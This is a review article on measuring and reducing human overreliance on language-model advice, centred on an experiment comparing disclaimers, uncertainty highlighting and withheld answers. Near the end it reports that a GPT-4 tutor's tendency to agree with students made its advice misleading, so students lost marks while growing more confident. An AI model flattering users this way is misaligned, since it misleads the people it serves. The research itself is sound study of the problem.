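# Disclaimers, token-level uncertainty and withheld answers as remedies for overreliance on language models

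## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, occurs when following the model's advice worsens or fails to improve a person's answer. Underreliance occurs when a person rejects advice that would have improved their answer. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own answer and keeping one's own answer otherwise. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automated machinery, called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse".

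Overreliance can cause harm. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that an LLM had invented, and programmers who accept generated code with security holes. Designers have tried to reduce overreliance by adding a standing warning to verify the answer, colouring the words the model was unsure of, or leaving out the final answer and showing only the reasoning. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared all three in one experiment. Judging any of these remedies requires measuring both overreliance and underreliance, because a remedy that made people ignore the model would eliminate overreliance but also every benefit of its advice.

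### Reliance, trust and verification

Reliance is a behavior, so an observer can see whether a person changed their answer to match the advice. Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may generally trust the adviser but reject a particular recommendation.

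Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, which only partly predict behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people did. Some studies measure only stated reliance. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) asked 134 industrial decision-makers how willing they would be to rely on a system for later decisions. They called the result "intended reliance", which comes before behaviour and may differ from it.

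Verification is separate from reliance and means checking the advice, for instance by opening a cited source or searching elsewhere. A person who accepts a correct answer without checking it has relied appropriately by the definition above, though partly by luck. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording source clicks and follow-up questions alongside reliance, because heavy reliance with little checking may indicate a problem that the usual scores don't show.

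Fluent text makes checking seem unnecessary. LLMs present invented claims in the same assured prose as true ones, and readers take unhedged statements as confident. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in the output of a GPT-4 chatbot. They had 77 participants use the chatbot for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan, then looked for the errors in the finished work. Participants with high overreliance copied and pasted often and skipped the careful first reading of the task. Some hesitated over a false claim, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and then adopted the claim anyway, so trying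 to check an answer does not guarantee that a person will reject a wrong one. All participants saw fluent text, so the study cannot isolate fluency as the cause. The researchers had also told participants to complete the tasks with the LLM, which may have raised reliance.

### The two-stage design

To tell whether advice changed a participant's answer, an experimenter has to know what the answer was before the advice. In a two-stage design, the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Psychologists developed this design to study advice between humans and called it the "judge-advisor system", in which the advisor only recommends and the judge decides. The design has become standard in research on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 used two or more steps.

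*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that the first answer also gives researchers a benchmark, which is the best performance possible from combining the person's information with the AI's. Researchers can compare actual decisions with this benchmark and with the results of using the person or the AI alone.

Bo and colleagues also argue that requiring participants to answer before they see the advice makes them engage with the question. Paid online participants have little stake in it and may simply copy advice that appears with it, which inflates overreliance. The design resembles a student who attempts a problem and then consults ChatGPT, but it is less realistic for the many people who ask first and think afterwards. People may also defend an answer they have recorded, which would lower their reliance on both good and bad advice.

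Researchers then exclude cases in which the participant's first answer already matches the advice. If a participant chooses option B, the model recommends B, and the participant stays with B, researchers cannot tell whether the participant relied on the model or on themselves. Schemmer and colleagues give this reason and add that if the final answer differs from the one the person and the AI agreed on, the change came from further thought, so it makes little sense to call it either kind of reliance.

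In numerical tasks exact matches are rare, so experimenters have to decide how close counts as agreement. Bo and colleagues asked participants to estimate the number of beans in a jar. They treated a first estimate within 10% of the advice as agreement, and added a margin of 50 beans because 10% of a small number is very little. A stricter limit of 5% without the margin produced similar patterns of statistical significance. After excluding agreements, they kept just under 90% of cases in each of their tasks.

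### Four outcomes and three measures

When a person and a model disagree, the outcome depends on whether following the model's advice would improve the answer and whether the person follows it. The table shows the four possible outcomes, using Bo and colleagues' names for them and invented counts for 100 good and 100 bad pieces of advice.

| | Person follows the advice | Person keeps own answer |
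|---|---|---|
| **Good advice** (following it would improve the answer) | Positive LLM reliance (PL): 70 | Negative self-reliance (NS), which is underreliance: 30 |
| **Bad advice** (following it would worsen or fail to improve the answer) | Negative LLM reliance (NL), which is overreliance: 50 | Positive self-reliance (PS): 50 |

Relative LLM reliance (RLR) is the share of good advice that people followed:

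RLR = PL / (PL + NS) = 70 / 100 = 0.70

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of bad advice that people refused:

RSR = PS / (PS + NL) = 50 / 100 = 0.50

Neither number means much alone. Someone who accepts everything has a perfect RLR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who rejects everything has the reverse. The appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) combines them. Since RSR is the share of bad advice refused, 1 minus RSR is the share of bad advice followed, and the ratio compares the two rates of following:

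ARR = RLR / (1 − RSR) = 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4

People in the example follow good advice 1.4 times as often as bad. An ARR of 1 means they follow good and bad advice at the same rate, and a value below 1 means they follow bad advice more often than good. The ARR has the same form as the likelihood ratio of a diagnostic test, which divides the rate of positive results among the sick by the rate among the healthy.

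After a warning or another remedy, ARR can rise even though people make more mistakes, so RLR and RSR have to appear beside it. Suppose people follow 70 of 100 good pieces of advice and 50 of 100 bad ones, and after a warning they follow only 35 and 20. ARR rises from 1.4 to 1.75, but right decisions fall from 120 out of 200 (70 followed, 50 refused) to 115 (35 followed, 80 refused). ARR does separate lower reliance from better judgement. If people instead followed 56 good pieces and 40 bad ones after the warning, overreliance would drop by a fifth and ARR would stay at 1.4.

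A single score for all decisions can hide how often people follow wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

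### Where the measures come from

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the first two measures in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), after studies had found that people often fail to ignore incorrect AI advice. They refined the measures in the 2023 paper. They call RLR "relative AI reliance", plot it against RSR, and call the resulting point the "appropriateness of reliance". The ideal is 1 on both measures, but they expect nobody to reach it, partly because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

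They use the term "appropriate reliance" only when a person with AI advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. This stricter sense describes the results of a whole set of decisions, whereas in the sense used for single decisions, a person can rely appropriately on one question and inappropriately on the next. Bo and colleagues applied the measures to language models, renamed the first and added the ratio.

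The 2023 experiment shows why the ratio is worth calculating. Two hundred participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing a text classifier's verdict. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the verdict. This differs from highlighting words a language model was unsure of. Half of the verdicts in the test set were wrong.

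| Condition | Good advice followed | Bad advice refused | Mean trust rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.59% | 71.87% | 4.45 |
| Verdict with highlighting | 38.87% | 69.45% | 4.40 |

The gain in following good advice was of borderline significance (p = 0.05), and the small loss in refusing bad advice was not significant. Trust barely differed between the groups although behaviour did, which is another reason to distinguish the two. The first group refused 71.87% of the bad advice, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But those participants mostly stuck to their first answers, whatever the classifier recommended. They followed 28.13% of the bad advice and 29.59% of the good, so dividing the averages gives an ARR of about 1.05. With highlighting, the same division gives about 1.27.

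Other researchers define excessive reliance differently, so a figure for overreliance means little unless the reader knows which criterion was used. Figliè and colleagues list three criteria in use. By one, people overrely if they accept advice more often than the system is right. In the invented example, people accept 120 of 200 pieces of advice, or 60%, from a system that is right half the time (counting good advice as right), so they overrely by this criterion. By another, reliance is excessive only if people accept incorrect suggestions more often than correct ones, which the people in the example do not do. The most recent criterion also depends on the person's own answer. Reliance is excessive if people who would have been right accept wrong advice at a higher rate than people who would have been wrong accept right advice, which amounts to an ARR below 1.

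### Weight of advice

With multiple-choice questions a person either switches to the recommended option or does not. With estimates people can move part of the way, and researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 400 beans, sees advice of 600 and settles on 550 has moved 150 of the 200 beans between their guess and the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person didn't move, and 1 means they fully adopted the advice. Negative values mean they moved away from the advice, and values above 1 mean they went past it.

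The formula doesn't include the true value, so it cannot distinguish good reliance from bad. The move to 550 was a large improvement if the jar holds 590 beans but a mistake if it holds 410. To calculate RLR and RSR, researchers need the true count and a threshold for how large a move counts as following the advice. Bo and colleagues tried three thresholds. They counted the same participants as relying on the advice in 79.7% of trials with a threshold of 0.01, 60.7% with 0.5 and 32.7% with 0.99.

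The formula also becomes unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the denominator is small. One participant changed their estimate from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of (4,480 − 600) / (544 − 600), or about −69.3. Bo and colleagues excluded values above 5 or below −5 from their analysis of the weights.

### Hard cases

Suppose the correct option is B, the participant first chooses C, and the model recommends D. Bo and colleagues count a switch to D as overreliance, because the advice brings no improvement and people who work on the problem themselves may at least learn from it. By the same rule, a participant who stays with C gets credit for positive self-reliance despite being wrong. Schemmer and colleagues give that credit only to people whose first answer was right. The participant and the model cannot give different wrong answers when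 there are only two options, but they often do in the five-option logic questions that Bo and colleagues used, where participants' first answers were right only 36.0% of the time. RSR values from the two experiments are therefore not comparable.

Advice can also be wrong and still worth taking. One of the jars in the 2025 experiment held 856 jellybeans. Advice of 600 helps a person who guessed 300, because the advice is off by 256 and the guess was off by 556, so Bo and colleagues class following it as positive reliance. The same advice is bad for a person who guessed 800, who was off by only 56. The quality of advice in such a task depends on the person's own guess, so it cannot be determined in advance from a list of correct and incorrect outputs.

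Overreliance is even harder to classify when people move only partway toward the advice. Suppose the person who guessed 800 now sees advice of 950, which is further from the truth than the guess (94 beans against 56). Adopting the advice in full would make the answer worse, but moving a third of the way gives 850, which is almost exact. Whether this counts as overreliance depends on whether one classifies by the quality of the advice or of the final answer.

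Leaving out cases where the person and the model agree makes sense for measuring reliance, but agreement can have effects of its own. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A person who has made a mistake and finds the model making the same one may well stop looking for it, and RLR and RSR do not measure this effect. Researchers disagree about how to classify such cases. In Raees and Papangelis's comparison, a shared mistake that goes uncorrected is overreliance under the traditional approach, is left out under the framework of Schemmer and colleagues, and is "detrimental reliance" under a third approach, which looks at the dominance of technology over its users. Of the 22 reviewed experiments, ten followed the traditional approach, ten followed that of Schemmer and colleagues, and two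 followed the third.

One-stage studies show the question and the advice together and record only whether the final answer agrees with the advice. They therefore cannot distinguish following wrong advice from making the same mistake independently. If a person receives 100 wrong recommendations, 30 may match mistakes the person would have made anyway. If the person follows 35 of the other 70, a one-stage study reports overreliance of 65%. A two-stage study, which records the person's own answer before showing the advice, excludes the 30 and reports 35 out of 70, or 50%, for the same behavior. The gap will be wider on difficult questions, where people make more of the model's mistakes unaided.

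All of these measures require a recommendation that someone can accept or refuse, which much ordinary chatbot use doesn't include. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to score a user who accepts a model's argument but rejects its recommendation, or the reverse. They also observe that in a long conversation, the model may influence the user through how it framed the problem several turns earlier. For writing tasks, they suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final draft. Like the weight of advice for numbers, this measures how much the user adopted but not whether it was any good.

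## An experiment that compared all three

Bo and colleagues presented their experiment in 2025 at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. They tested whether a disclaimer, uncertainty highlighting or a withheld answer would lead people to rely on an LLM more appropriately, or would only make them rely on it less. Four groups answered the same questions, each with a different form of advice. The researchers registered the design and analysis plan before collecting data, which left them less room to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

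### Participants and questions

The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All lived in the United States, spoke fluent English and had completed at least 50 earlier tasks with a success rate of 98% or more. Three failed attention checks, which left 397: 99 in the control group, 100 in the disclaimer group, 98 in the highlighting group and 100 in the group with withheld answers. Just over half used AI chatbots at least weekly, and 29.7% used them rarely or never. How often people used chatbots did not correlate significantly with how much they relied on the advice in either task.

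Each participant answered two logic questions and two estimation questions. The logic questions came from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and one concerned bicycle helmets. Where helmets are optional off the road, cyclists who always wear one are less likely to have a collision than those who wear one only on the road. Yet laws that make helmets compulsory at all times do not reduce the total number of collisions. Participants chose which of five statements best resolved this discrepancy. The right answer, option C, was that only very careful riders wear a helmet when the law does not require it. These riders are safer because they are careful, so forcing careless riders to wear helmets prevents few collisions. The wrong answers included option E, that places with compulsory helmets are more urban.

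For the estimation questions, participants looked at a picture of a glass jar and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans it held. Both tasks used the two-stage design. A participant who first chose E on the helmet question might then see advice favouring C, next to a reminder of their answer and a note that ChatGPT did not know their choice.

Participants received $1.28 for a session that typically lasted just under ten minutes. They could also earn a bonus of up to $0.26, and the average bonus was $0.07. To earn it, they had to estimate within 10% of the true count, and they had two chances per question, one before the advice and one after.

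GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the advice in advance. On the logic questions, the researchers showed correct and incorrect advice equally often. On each jar question, they showed participants one of five figures at random. They controlled the quality of the advice to see how people responded to both good and bad advice, since a model that was nearly always right would have given them few chances to observe overreliance. The experiment therefore cannot show how accurate people would be when using GPT-4o in practice.

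Pilot data had suggested that about 200 answers per group would be enough to detect a change of 0.4 in the ARR. With two questions per task, that meant 100 people per group. An experiment of this size could easily miss smaller improvements.

### How the researchers made each version

The control group saw a plain recommendation with an explanation. On the helmet question, the correct advice was option C, with the explanation that people who choose to wear helmets are more careful riders, and that a compulsory law makes less careful riders wear them without changing how they ride.

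The disclaimer group saw the same text with one sentence added at the end. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and gave as the reason that the model might not know the whole context. The researchers got this wording by prompting the LLM to disclose its limitations, and they attached it to all advice, good or bad.

For the highlighting group, the researchers coloured the words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability. Strong red marked log probabilities below −1, and light pink marked those between −1 and −0.5. If the logarithms are natural, these limits correspond to probabilities of about 37% and 61%. The researchers extended the colour to the whole word when it covered only part of one, and removed it from articles such as "the" where it did not affect the meaning. Every page with advice explained that red meant uncertain and pink slightly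 uncertain, but participants did not learn how the researchers had measured this. In the published example of the helmet question, the highlighted text also differs slightly in wording from the control text, so colour may not have been the only difference between the two groups.

The researchers withheld the answer on the logic questions by instructing GPT-4o to argue for an option in paraphrase without stating it. The resulting helmet advice never mentions option C, but it includes the claim that only inherently cautious riders are likely to wear helmets voluntarily. That claim is so close to the wording of option C that a participant only had to match the two sentences. The advice is also longer than the control version, at about 120 words compared with 85.

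Withholding the answer left participants with more work on the estimates, which required arithmetic, than on the other task, which required only reading. The ordinary advice for the chickpea jar assumed a jar 12 cm tall and 7 cm wide, with a volume of 461 cubic centimetres, and a volume of 0.52 cubic centimetres per chickpea. It divided the first volume by the second to get 887 chickpeas. The researchers deleted this division by hand, and the published example ends with a hint to divide the volume of the jar by that of a single chickpea. Participants who wanted the model's figure had to do the division themselves.

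### Reliance on the logic questions

The researchers pooled the answers in each group and calculated the three measures. They used a permutation test to compare an intervention with the control group, randomly shuffling the data between the two groups many times and recalculating the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the real one, which estimates how often chance alone would do so. They called a result significant when its p-value was below .05.

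| LSAT logic questions | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed (RLR) | 0.66 | 0.71 (p = .2) | 0.52 (p = .1) | 0.58 (p = .2) |
| Bad advice refused (RSR) | 0.44 | 0.56 (p = .05) | 0.62 (p = .01) | 0.63 (p = .002) |
| Appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) | 1.17 | 1.62 (p = .04) | 1.35 (p = .2) | 1.54 (p = .09) |

The control group followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad, so these participants were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. With highlighting, people followed 38% of the bad advice, a drop of 18 percentage points, but they also followed 14 points less of the good advice. Withholding answers had a similar effect, reducing the bad advice followed by 19 points and the good by 8. In both groups the drop in overreliance was significant, but the drop in good advice followed and the rise in ARR were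 not.

With the disclaimer, people followed bad advice 12 points less often and good advice 5 points more often. Neither of the other interventions reduced both overreliance and underreliance on the logic questions, and the disclaimer produced the experiment's only significant rise in ARR. Bo and colleagues concluded that a fixed, persistent message may produce appropriate reliance more effectively than more specialised methods.

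### Reliance on the estimates

The disclaimer did not have this success on the jars. The researchers calculated the measures at three thresholds for the weight of advice: above 0.01 (any move towards the model's figure), above 0.5 (a move of more than halfway) and above 0.99 (practically full adoption).

| Jar estimates | Good advice followed (RLR) | Bad advice refused (RSR) | Appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) |
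|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight above 0.01** | | | |
| Control | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.07 |
| Disclaimer | 0.91 (p = .4) | 0.22 (p = .1) | 1.17 (p = .2) |
| Highlighting | 0.93 (p = .3) | 0.23 (p = .1) | 1.20 (p = .1) |
| Withheld answer | 0.67 (p < .001) | 0.43 (p = .004) | 1.18 (p = .2) |
| **Weight above 0.5** | | | |
| Control | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| Disclaimer | 0.74 (p = .2) | 0.47 (p = .1) | 1.38 (p = .4) |
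| Highlighting | 0.80 (p = .5) | 0.42 (p = .3) | 1.37 (p = .4) |
| Withheld answer | 0.45 (p = .17) | 0.55 (p = .007) | 1.01 (p = .1) |
| **Weight above 0.99** | | | |
| Control | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.45 |
| Disclaimer | 0.39 (p = .2) | 0.79 (p = .02) | 1.91 (p = .2) |
| Highlighting | 0.30 (p = .02) | 0.77 (p = .05) | 1.34 (p = .4) |
| Withheld answer | 0.34 (p = .05) | 0.67 (p = .5) | 1.03 (p = .1) |

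No intervention raised the ARR significantly at any threshold. The control group moved at least a little towards 91% of the good advice and 85% of the bad. Withholding the final figure reduced these shares to 67% and 57%. People ignored more bad advice but also far more good advice, so the ratio hardly changed. At the middle threshold, participants who were not given the final figure followed good and bad advice equally often, 45% of the time. Bo and colleagues suggest that some participants skipped the division because they were satisfied with their own guess or thought the calculation was not worth the effort.

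Highlighting left the number of people who revised their answers almost unchanged. It mainly reduced how often people adopted the model's figure completely, from 47% to 30% of cases with good advice. The disclaimer significantly reduced full adoption of bad advice, from 32% to 21%. Both the disclaimer (p = .03) and withholding the answer (p = .005) lowered the average weight people gave to the advice.

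The strictest threshold, 0.99, works poorly for withheld answers because those participants never saw the exact figure. Suppose someone guesses 500 chickpeas, does the division roughly in their head and settles on 850. They have tried to follow the advice of 887, but their weight of advice is 350/387, or 0.90, so they count as not following it, while someone who rounds up to 900 counts as following it. This may explain part of the low RLR in that group at 0.99. The group's weights were also unusually spread out, and some were negative or above 1.

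One p-value is hard to reconcile with the other results. At the middle threshold, the RLR fell from 0.80 in the control group to 0.45 with withheld answers. This is the largest fall in either task, yet its published p-value is .17. A smaller fall at the lowest threshold has a p-value below .001. After the researchers excluded agreements, each group had nearly 180 estimates left. Even if only a third of those involved good advice, a fall this large would normally be far beyond what chance produces. The RLR of 0.45 is consistent with the published ARR of 1.01, so the error, if there is one, probably lies in the p-value. The table also has an "r" in place of a "p" in one cell, so a typing mistake is possible. Bo and colleagues treat the fall in RLR as significant only at the lowest threshold.

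### Accuracy

None of the interventions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers compared with the control group. On the logic questions, accuracy across all four groups rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it, where random guessing would give 20%. The researchers calculated that participants could have reached 62.1% by choosing the correct answer whenever either their own initial answer or the model's was right. Participants therefore gained about 10 of the 26 percentage points available.

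The best possible score of 62.1% is lower than expected if the model was right half the time. Participants began with a wrong answer in 64% of cases, and correct advice in half of those would have raised the best possible score to 68%. A score of 62.1% implies that people with a wrong first answer received correct advice only about 41% of the time. Bo and colleagues do not explain the difference. It need not bias the RLR, which is a rate within good advice, or the RSR, which is a rate within bad advice, but it leaves fewer cases for calculating the RLR.

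The average error in the estimates was 45.7% of the true count before the advice and 47.0% after it. Participants initially guessed too low by an average of 20.2%, and the advice reduced this to 5.6%. Individual errors did not shrink because bad advice pushed some estimates away from the truth while good advice moved others closer. Always choosing the closer of the two figures would have reduced the average error to 29.0%.

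Equal accuracy is only weak evidence against the disclaimer. On the logic questions, people who reject bad advice often give a wrong answer of their own, which raises the RSR but not accuracy. If the published rates are accurate, the disclaimer would have raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, which an experiment with 200 answers per group could not reliably detect.

### The strength of the disclaimer result

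Of the twelve ARR comparisons, only the disclaimer's on the LSAT is significant, and Bo and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests. If no intervention had any effect, twelve tests at the .05 level would produce 0.6 significant results on average, so a single one is unremarkable. The disclaimer's p-value is .04. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below .017 even if it counted only the three LSAT comparisons.

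The evidence that the interventions reduce overreliance is stronger. The researchers made 36 comparisons with the control group across all three measures. About two would be significant by chance, but eight were. Five of those eight were increases in the share of bad advice that people refused, and each intervention had at least one such increase.

The p-value of .04 may also make the disclaimer's result look stronger than it is. A two-sided test, which counts differences in both directions, gives a p-value close to 1 when two groups are practically the same. In the estimation task, control and highlighting have the same RLR of 0.80 at the middle threshold, but the p-value is .5, and none of the 36 comparisons has a higher one. One-sided tests, which count only chance differences in the direction observed, would produce this pattern. A rough calculation from the published percentages, treating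 all answers as independent, gives a p-value for the disclaimer's ARR of about .04 with a one-sided test and about .08 with a two-sided one. Researchers can justify one-sided tests if they commit to a direction in advance, but Bo and colleagues flagged significant changes in both directions.

The answers are probably not independent, because each participant gave two per task, and a person who defers to the model on one question is likely to do so on the next. It is unclear from the description of the permutation test whether the shuffling kept each person's answers together. If it did not, the true p-values are probably somewhat higher.

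Neither half of the ratio changed significantly by itself. The share of bad advice refused rose with a p-value of .05, just short of the researchers' threshold, and the share of good advice followed rose with a p-value of .2. The second change matters more because it distinguishes the disclaimer from the other interventions on the LSAT. Based on the published percentages, each group had only about 50 cases in which the participant was wrong and the model right, so the rise in good advice followed, from 0.66 to 0.71, amounts to two or three answers.

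All of those answers were to just two logic questions. The permutation test accounts for variation among people but not among questions. The wrong explanations GPT-4o wrote for these two questions may have had flaws that a reader could find on a second look, and a warning to verify could have prompted one. If the wrong explanations had been more persuasive, the same warning might have had no effect. An experiment with dozens of questions could settle this, even with fewer answers to each.

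Some of the evidence does favour the disclaimer. Its ARR was above the control group's in all four comparisons, although three of these reuse the same estimates at different thresholds. At the strictest threshold its ARR was 1.91, against 1.45 for the control group. This difference was as large as on the LSAT, but it was not significant. Ibrahim and colleagues list studies that add correct reliance and correct self-reliance instead of taking a ratio. Adding RLR and RSR leaves the order on the LSAT unchanged, with 1.10 for the control group, 1.14 for highlighting, 1.21 for withheld answers and 1.27 for the disclaimer. On the estimates, the disclaimer's sum is only 0.02 to 0.07 above the control group's, depending on the threshold.

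The experiment gives little reason to prefer the disclaimer to the other interventions on the LSAT. Its ARR was 1.62 and that of withheld answers was 1.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers compared each intervention only with the control group, so finding a significant effect for one and not for another does not show that the two differ. The disclaimer did have a practical advantage, since it hardly increased the time people spent on the advice.

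Bo and colleagues take the difference between the two tasks as a warning that results may not carry over to other tasks. They point out that the advice on the jars was longer and more detailed, which may have led some people to adopt it as a shortcut and others to ignore it. The advice on the jars was also harder to check, because nobody can count the chickpeas in a picture of a full jar, while the passage about helmets contains everything needed to judge its argument.

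### What the setting leaves out

Participants could not do much of what the disclaimer told them to do. The researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could "verify" the advice only by rereading the question and thinking again. They also could not ask the model a follow-up question or request a second explanation, because the advice was a fixed text. In ordinary use, a warning might lead someone to open a source or challenge the chatbot, but the experiment could not have detected such a benefit.

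Every group, including the control group, had to answer alone before seeing the advice. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this is already a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. The experiment therefore measured what each intervention added for people who had already worked on the question. A disclaimer might have a larger effect on people who ask a chatbot first, because they overrely on it more, or a smaller effect, because they have no answer of their own to compare with the model's.

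The payments may also have affected the results. The researchers note that because participants could earn a bonus at both stages, some may have hedged by giving a different answer the second time. A participant unsure between E and C on the helmet question could choose E first and C afterwards, and be paid once if either was right. Such hedging would make people switch to good and bad advice alike and move the ARR towards 1 in every group. Participants also knew they were in an experiment, and some may have guessed that it concerned their reliance on the model and become more cautious than they would be at home.

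Each participant saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues doubt that its effect would last in long-term use, where people learn to ignore a warning that never changes. They did not train the highlighting group to read the colours, and they call their method of choosing which words to colour naive, so a more developed form of highlighting might do better. Their questions required no outside knowledge, which made the task fair to all participants but excluded the invented facts and sources that cause much of the harm from overreliance. The experiment also did not cover writing or programming, where there is no single recommendation to accept or refuse.

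### Later work

The experiment appears to have no published replication so far. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents an interface for tracing an LLM's answers about research papers to their evidence, cites it for the claim that simple, persistent disclaimers "can be effective", but doesn't mention that the improvement appeared on only one of two tasks. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advisers that organisations offer to the public, summarises the results more accurately, saying that all three interventions reduced overreliance in some configurations but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

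*The Transparency Trap* (2026), a newer study of disclaimers, measured attitudes instead of decisions. Participants gave 378 ratings of paragraphs of advice under different disclaimer conditions. Their average trust was 3.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer. They rated the disclaimers' influence on them at an average of 3.25 on the same scale, but their answers varied widely. People can be poor judges of what influenced them, and stated trust predicts behaviour only loosely, so these ratings neither support nor contradict the finding that a disclaimer changed which advice people followed on the LSAT.

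## Persistent disclaimers

A persistent disclaimer is the same warning shown with every answer. The best-known example is ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In the 2025 experiment, a similar warning produced the only significant rise in the ARR, which was on the logic questions. Participants could not tell from the warning which advice was bad, so any real improvement must have come from what they did after reading it.

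### What a standing warning can and cannot do

If a model answers 10% of questions wrongly and every answer has a disclaimer, the error rate among answers with disclaimers is also 10%. The disclaimer therefore gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Similarly, a medical test that comes out positive for every patient has a likelihood ratio of 1, so doctors can't use it to tell which patients are ill.

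A disclaimer may still lower people's opinion of the model as a whole, so that they reject more of its advice, good and bad. It may also remind them to check answers, which can help them tell right ones from wrong ones.

How much a disclaimer helps depends on how well people can check answers. For example, people might receive 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and follow each answer unless a check leads them to reject it. When they check, they catch 60% of the wrong answers and mistakenly reject 10% of the right ones. If they check a fifth of each kind, they follow 98 right answers and 88 wrong ones, a ratio of 1.11. If a disclaimer gets them to check half of each kind, they follow 95 right answers and 70 wrong ones, and the ratio rises to 1.36.

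Suppose the same people get questions they can't check effectively, so their checks lead them to reject 30% of right and wrong answers alike. They follow 94 of each before the disclaimer and 85 of each after it. They rely less on the model, but the ratio of right to wrong answers they follow stays at 1. A disclaimer should therefore help more with the logic questions in the 2025 experiment than with the jars.

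### Kinds of disclaimer

Readers can act more easily on a disclaimer that names a specific problem than on a general warning that errors are possible. A specific disclaimer might warn that the model often invents legal citations or that its information about prices is a year old.

Disclaimers can also be static, with the same wording every time, or varying, which means they change with the question or appear only with some answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, describe a varying one. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to interpret mammograms, it added a medical disclaimer to 34% of its answers overall, but to 52% of those about images with highly suspicious features. Because the disclaimer appeared more often in serious cases, it carried some information about the severity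 of the finding, but not about the chance that the model had misread the image.

A disclaimer can come from the interface or from the model. The company that runs a chatbot can put a fixed line on the screen, which appears whatever the model writes. Caveats that the model writes are part of its answer and can fit the question, but the company influences them only indirectly, through training or a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). They may also disappear when a new version of the model replaces the old one. The disclaimer in the 2025 experiment was a fixed sentence inside the model's answer, so it combined features of both.

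### Effects on people's decisions

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024), Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested model-written caveats on 199 students in a database course at a Canadian university. Two of the four researchers, Jessica Bo and Ashton Anderson, later worked on the 2025 experiment. The students were completing an assignment for bonus marks, so they had more at stake than paid online participants usually do. They first answered a question about locking protocols, which keep simultaneous users of a database from interfering with each other's changes. They could then revise their answer with the help of a GPT-4 chatbot tutor.

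For one group, the system prompt instructed the model to end each response with a disclaimer about its limitations and the need for students to be careful about accuracy. The model generated the wording itself. One version began "Remember to verify this information for your specific problem", nearly the same sentence as in the 2025 experiment.

The tutor gave poor advice. Students could tick any combination of five options, including "None of these", and often asked the tutor whether a particular option was correct. The researchers suspect that the model's tendency to agree with users made its replies unhelpful and sometimes misleading. When students revised their answers, they lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1, but their confidence in those answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale.

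| | With disclaimer | Without disclaimer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | .06 |
| Changes to the ticked options | 1.04 | 1.26 | .19 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | .03 |

Bo, Kumar and colleagues conclude that the disclaimers improved performance, which is a stronger claim than a p-value of .06 supports. The pattern is still encouraging. Students with the disclaimer made about a sixth fewer changes and lost only 0.05 marks, compared with the roughly 0.12 they would have lost if their changes had been as harmful as the other group's. The disclaimer may therefore have made students choose their changes better as well as make fewer, although chance could also explain a gap of this size.

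Because the tutor's help was mostly poor, students generally gained by ignoring it. The experiment cannot show whether the same disclaimer would have led them to ignore a good tutor, so it has no equivalent of the RLR.

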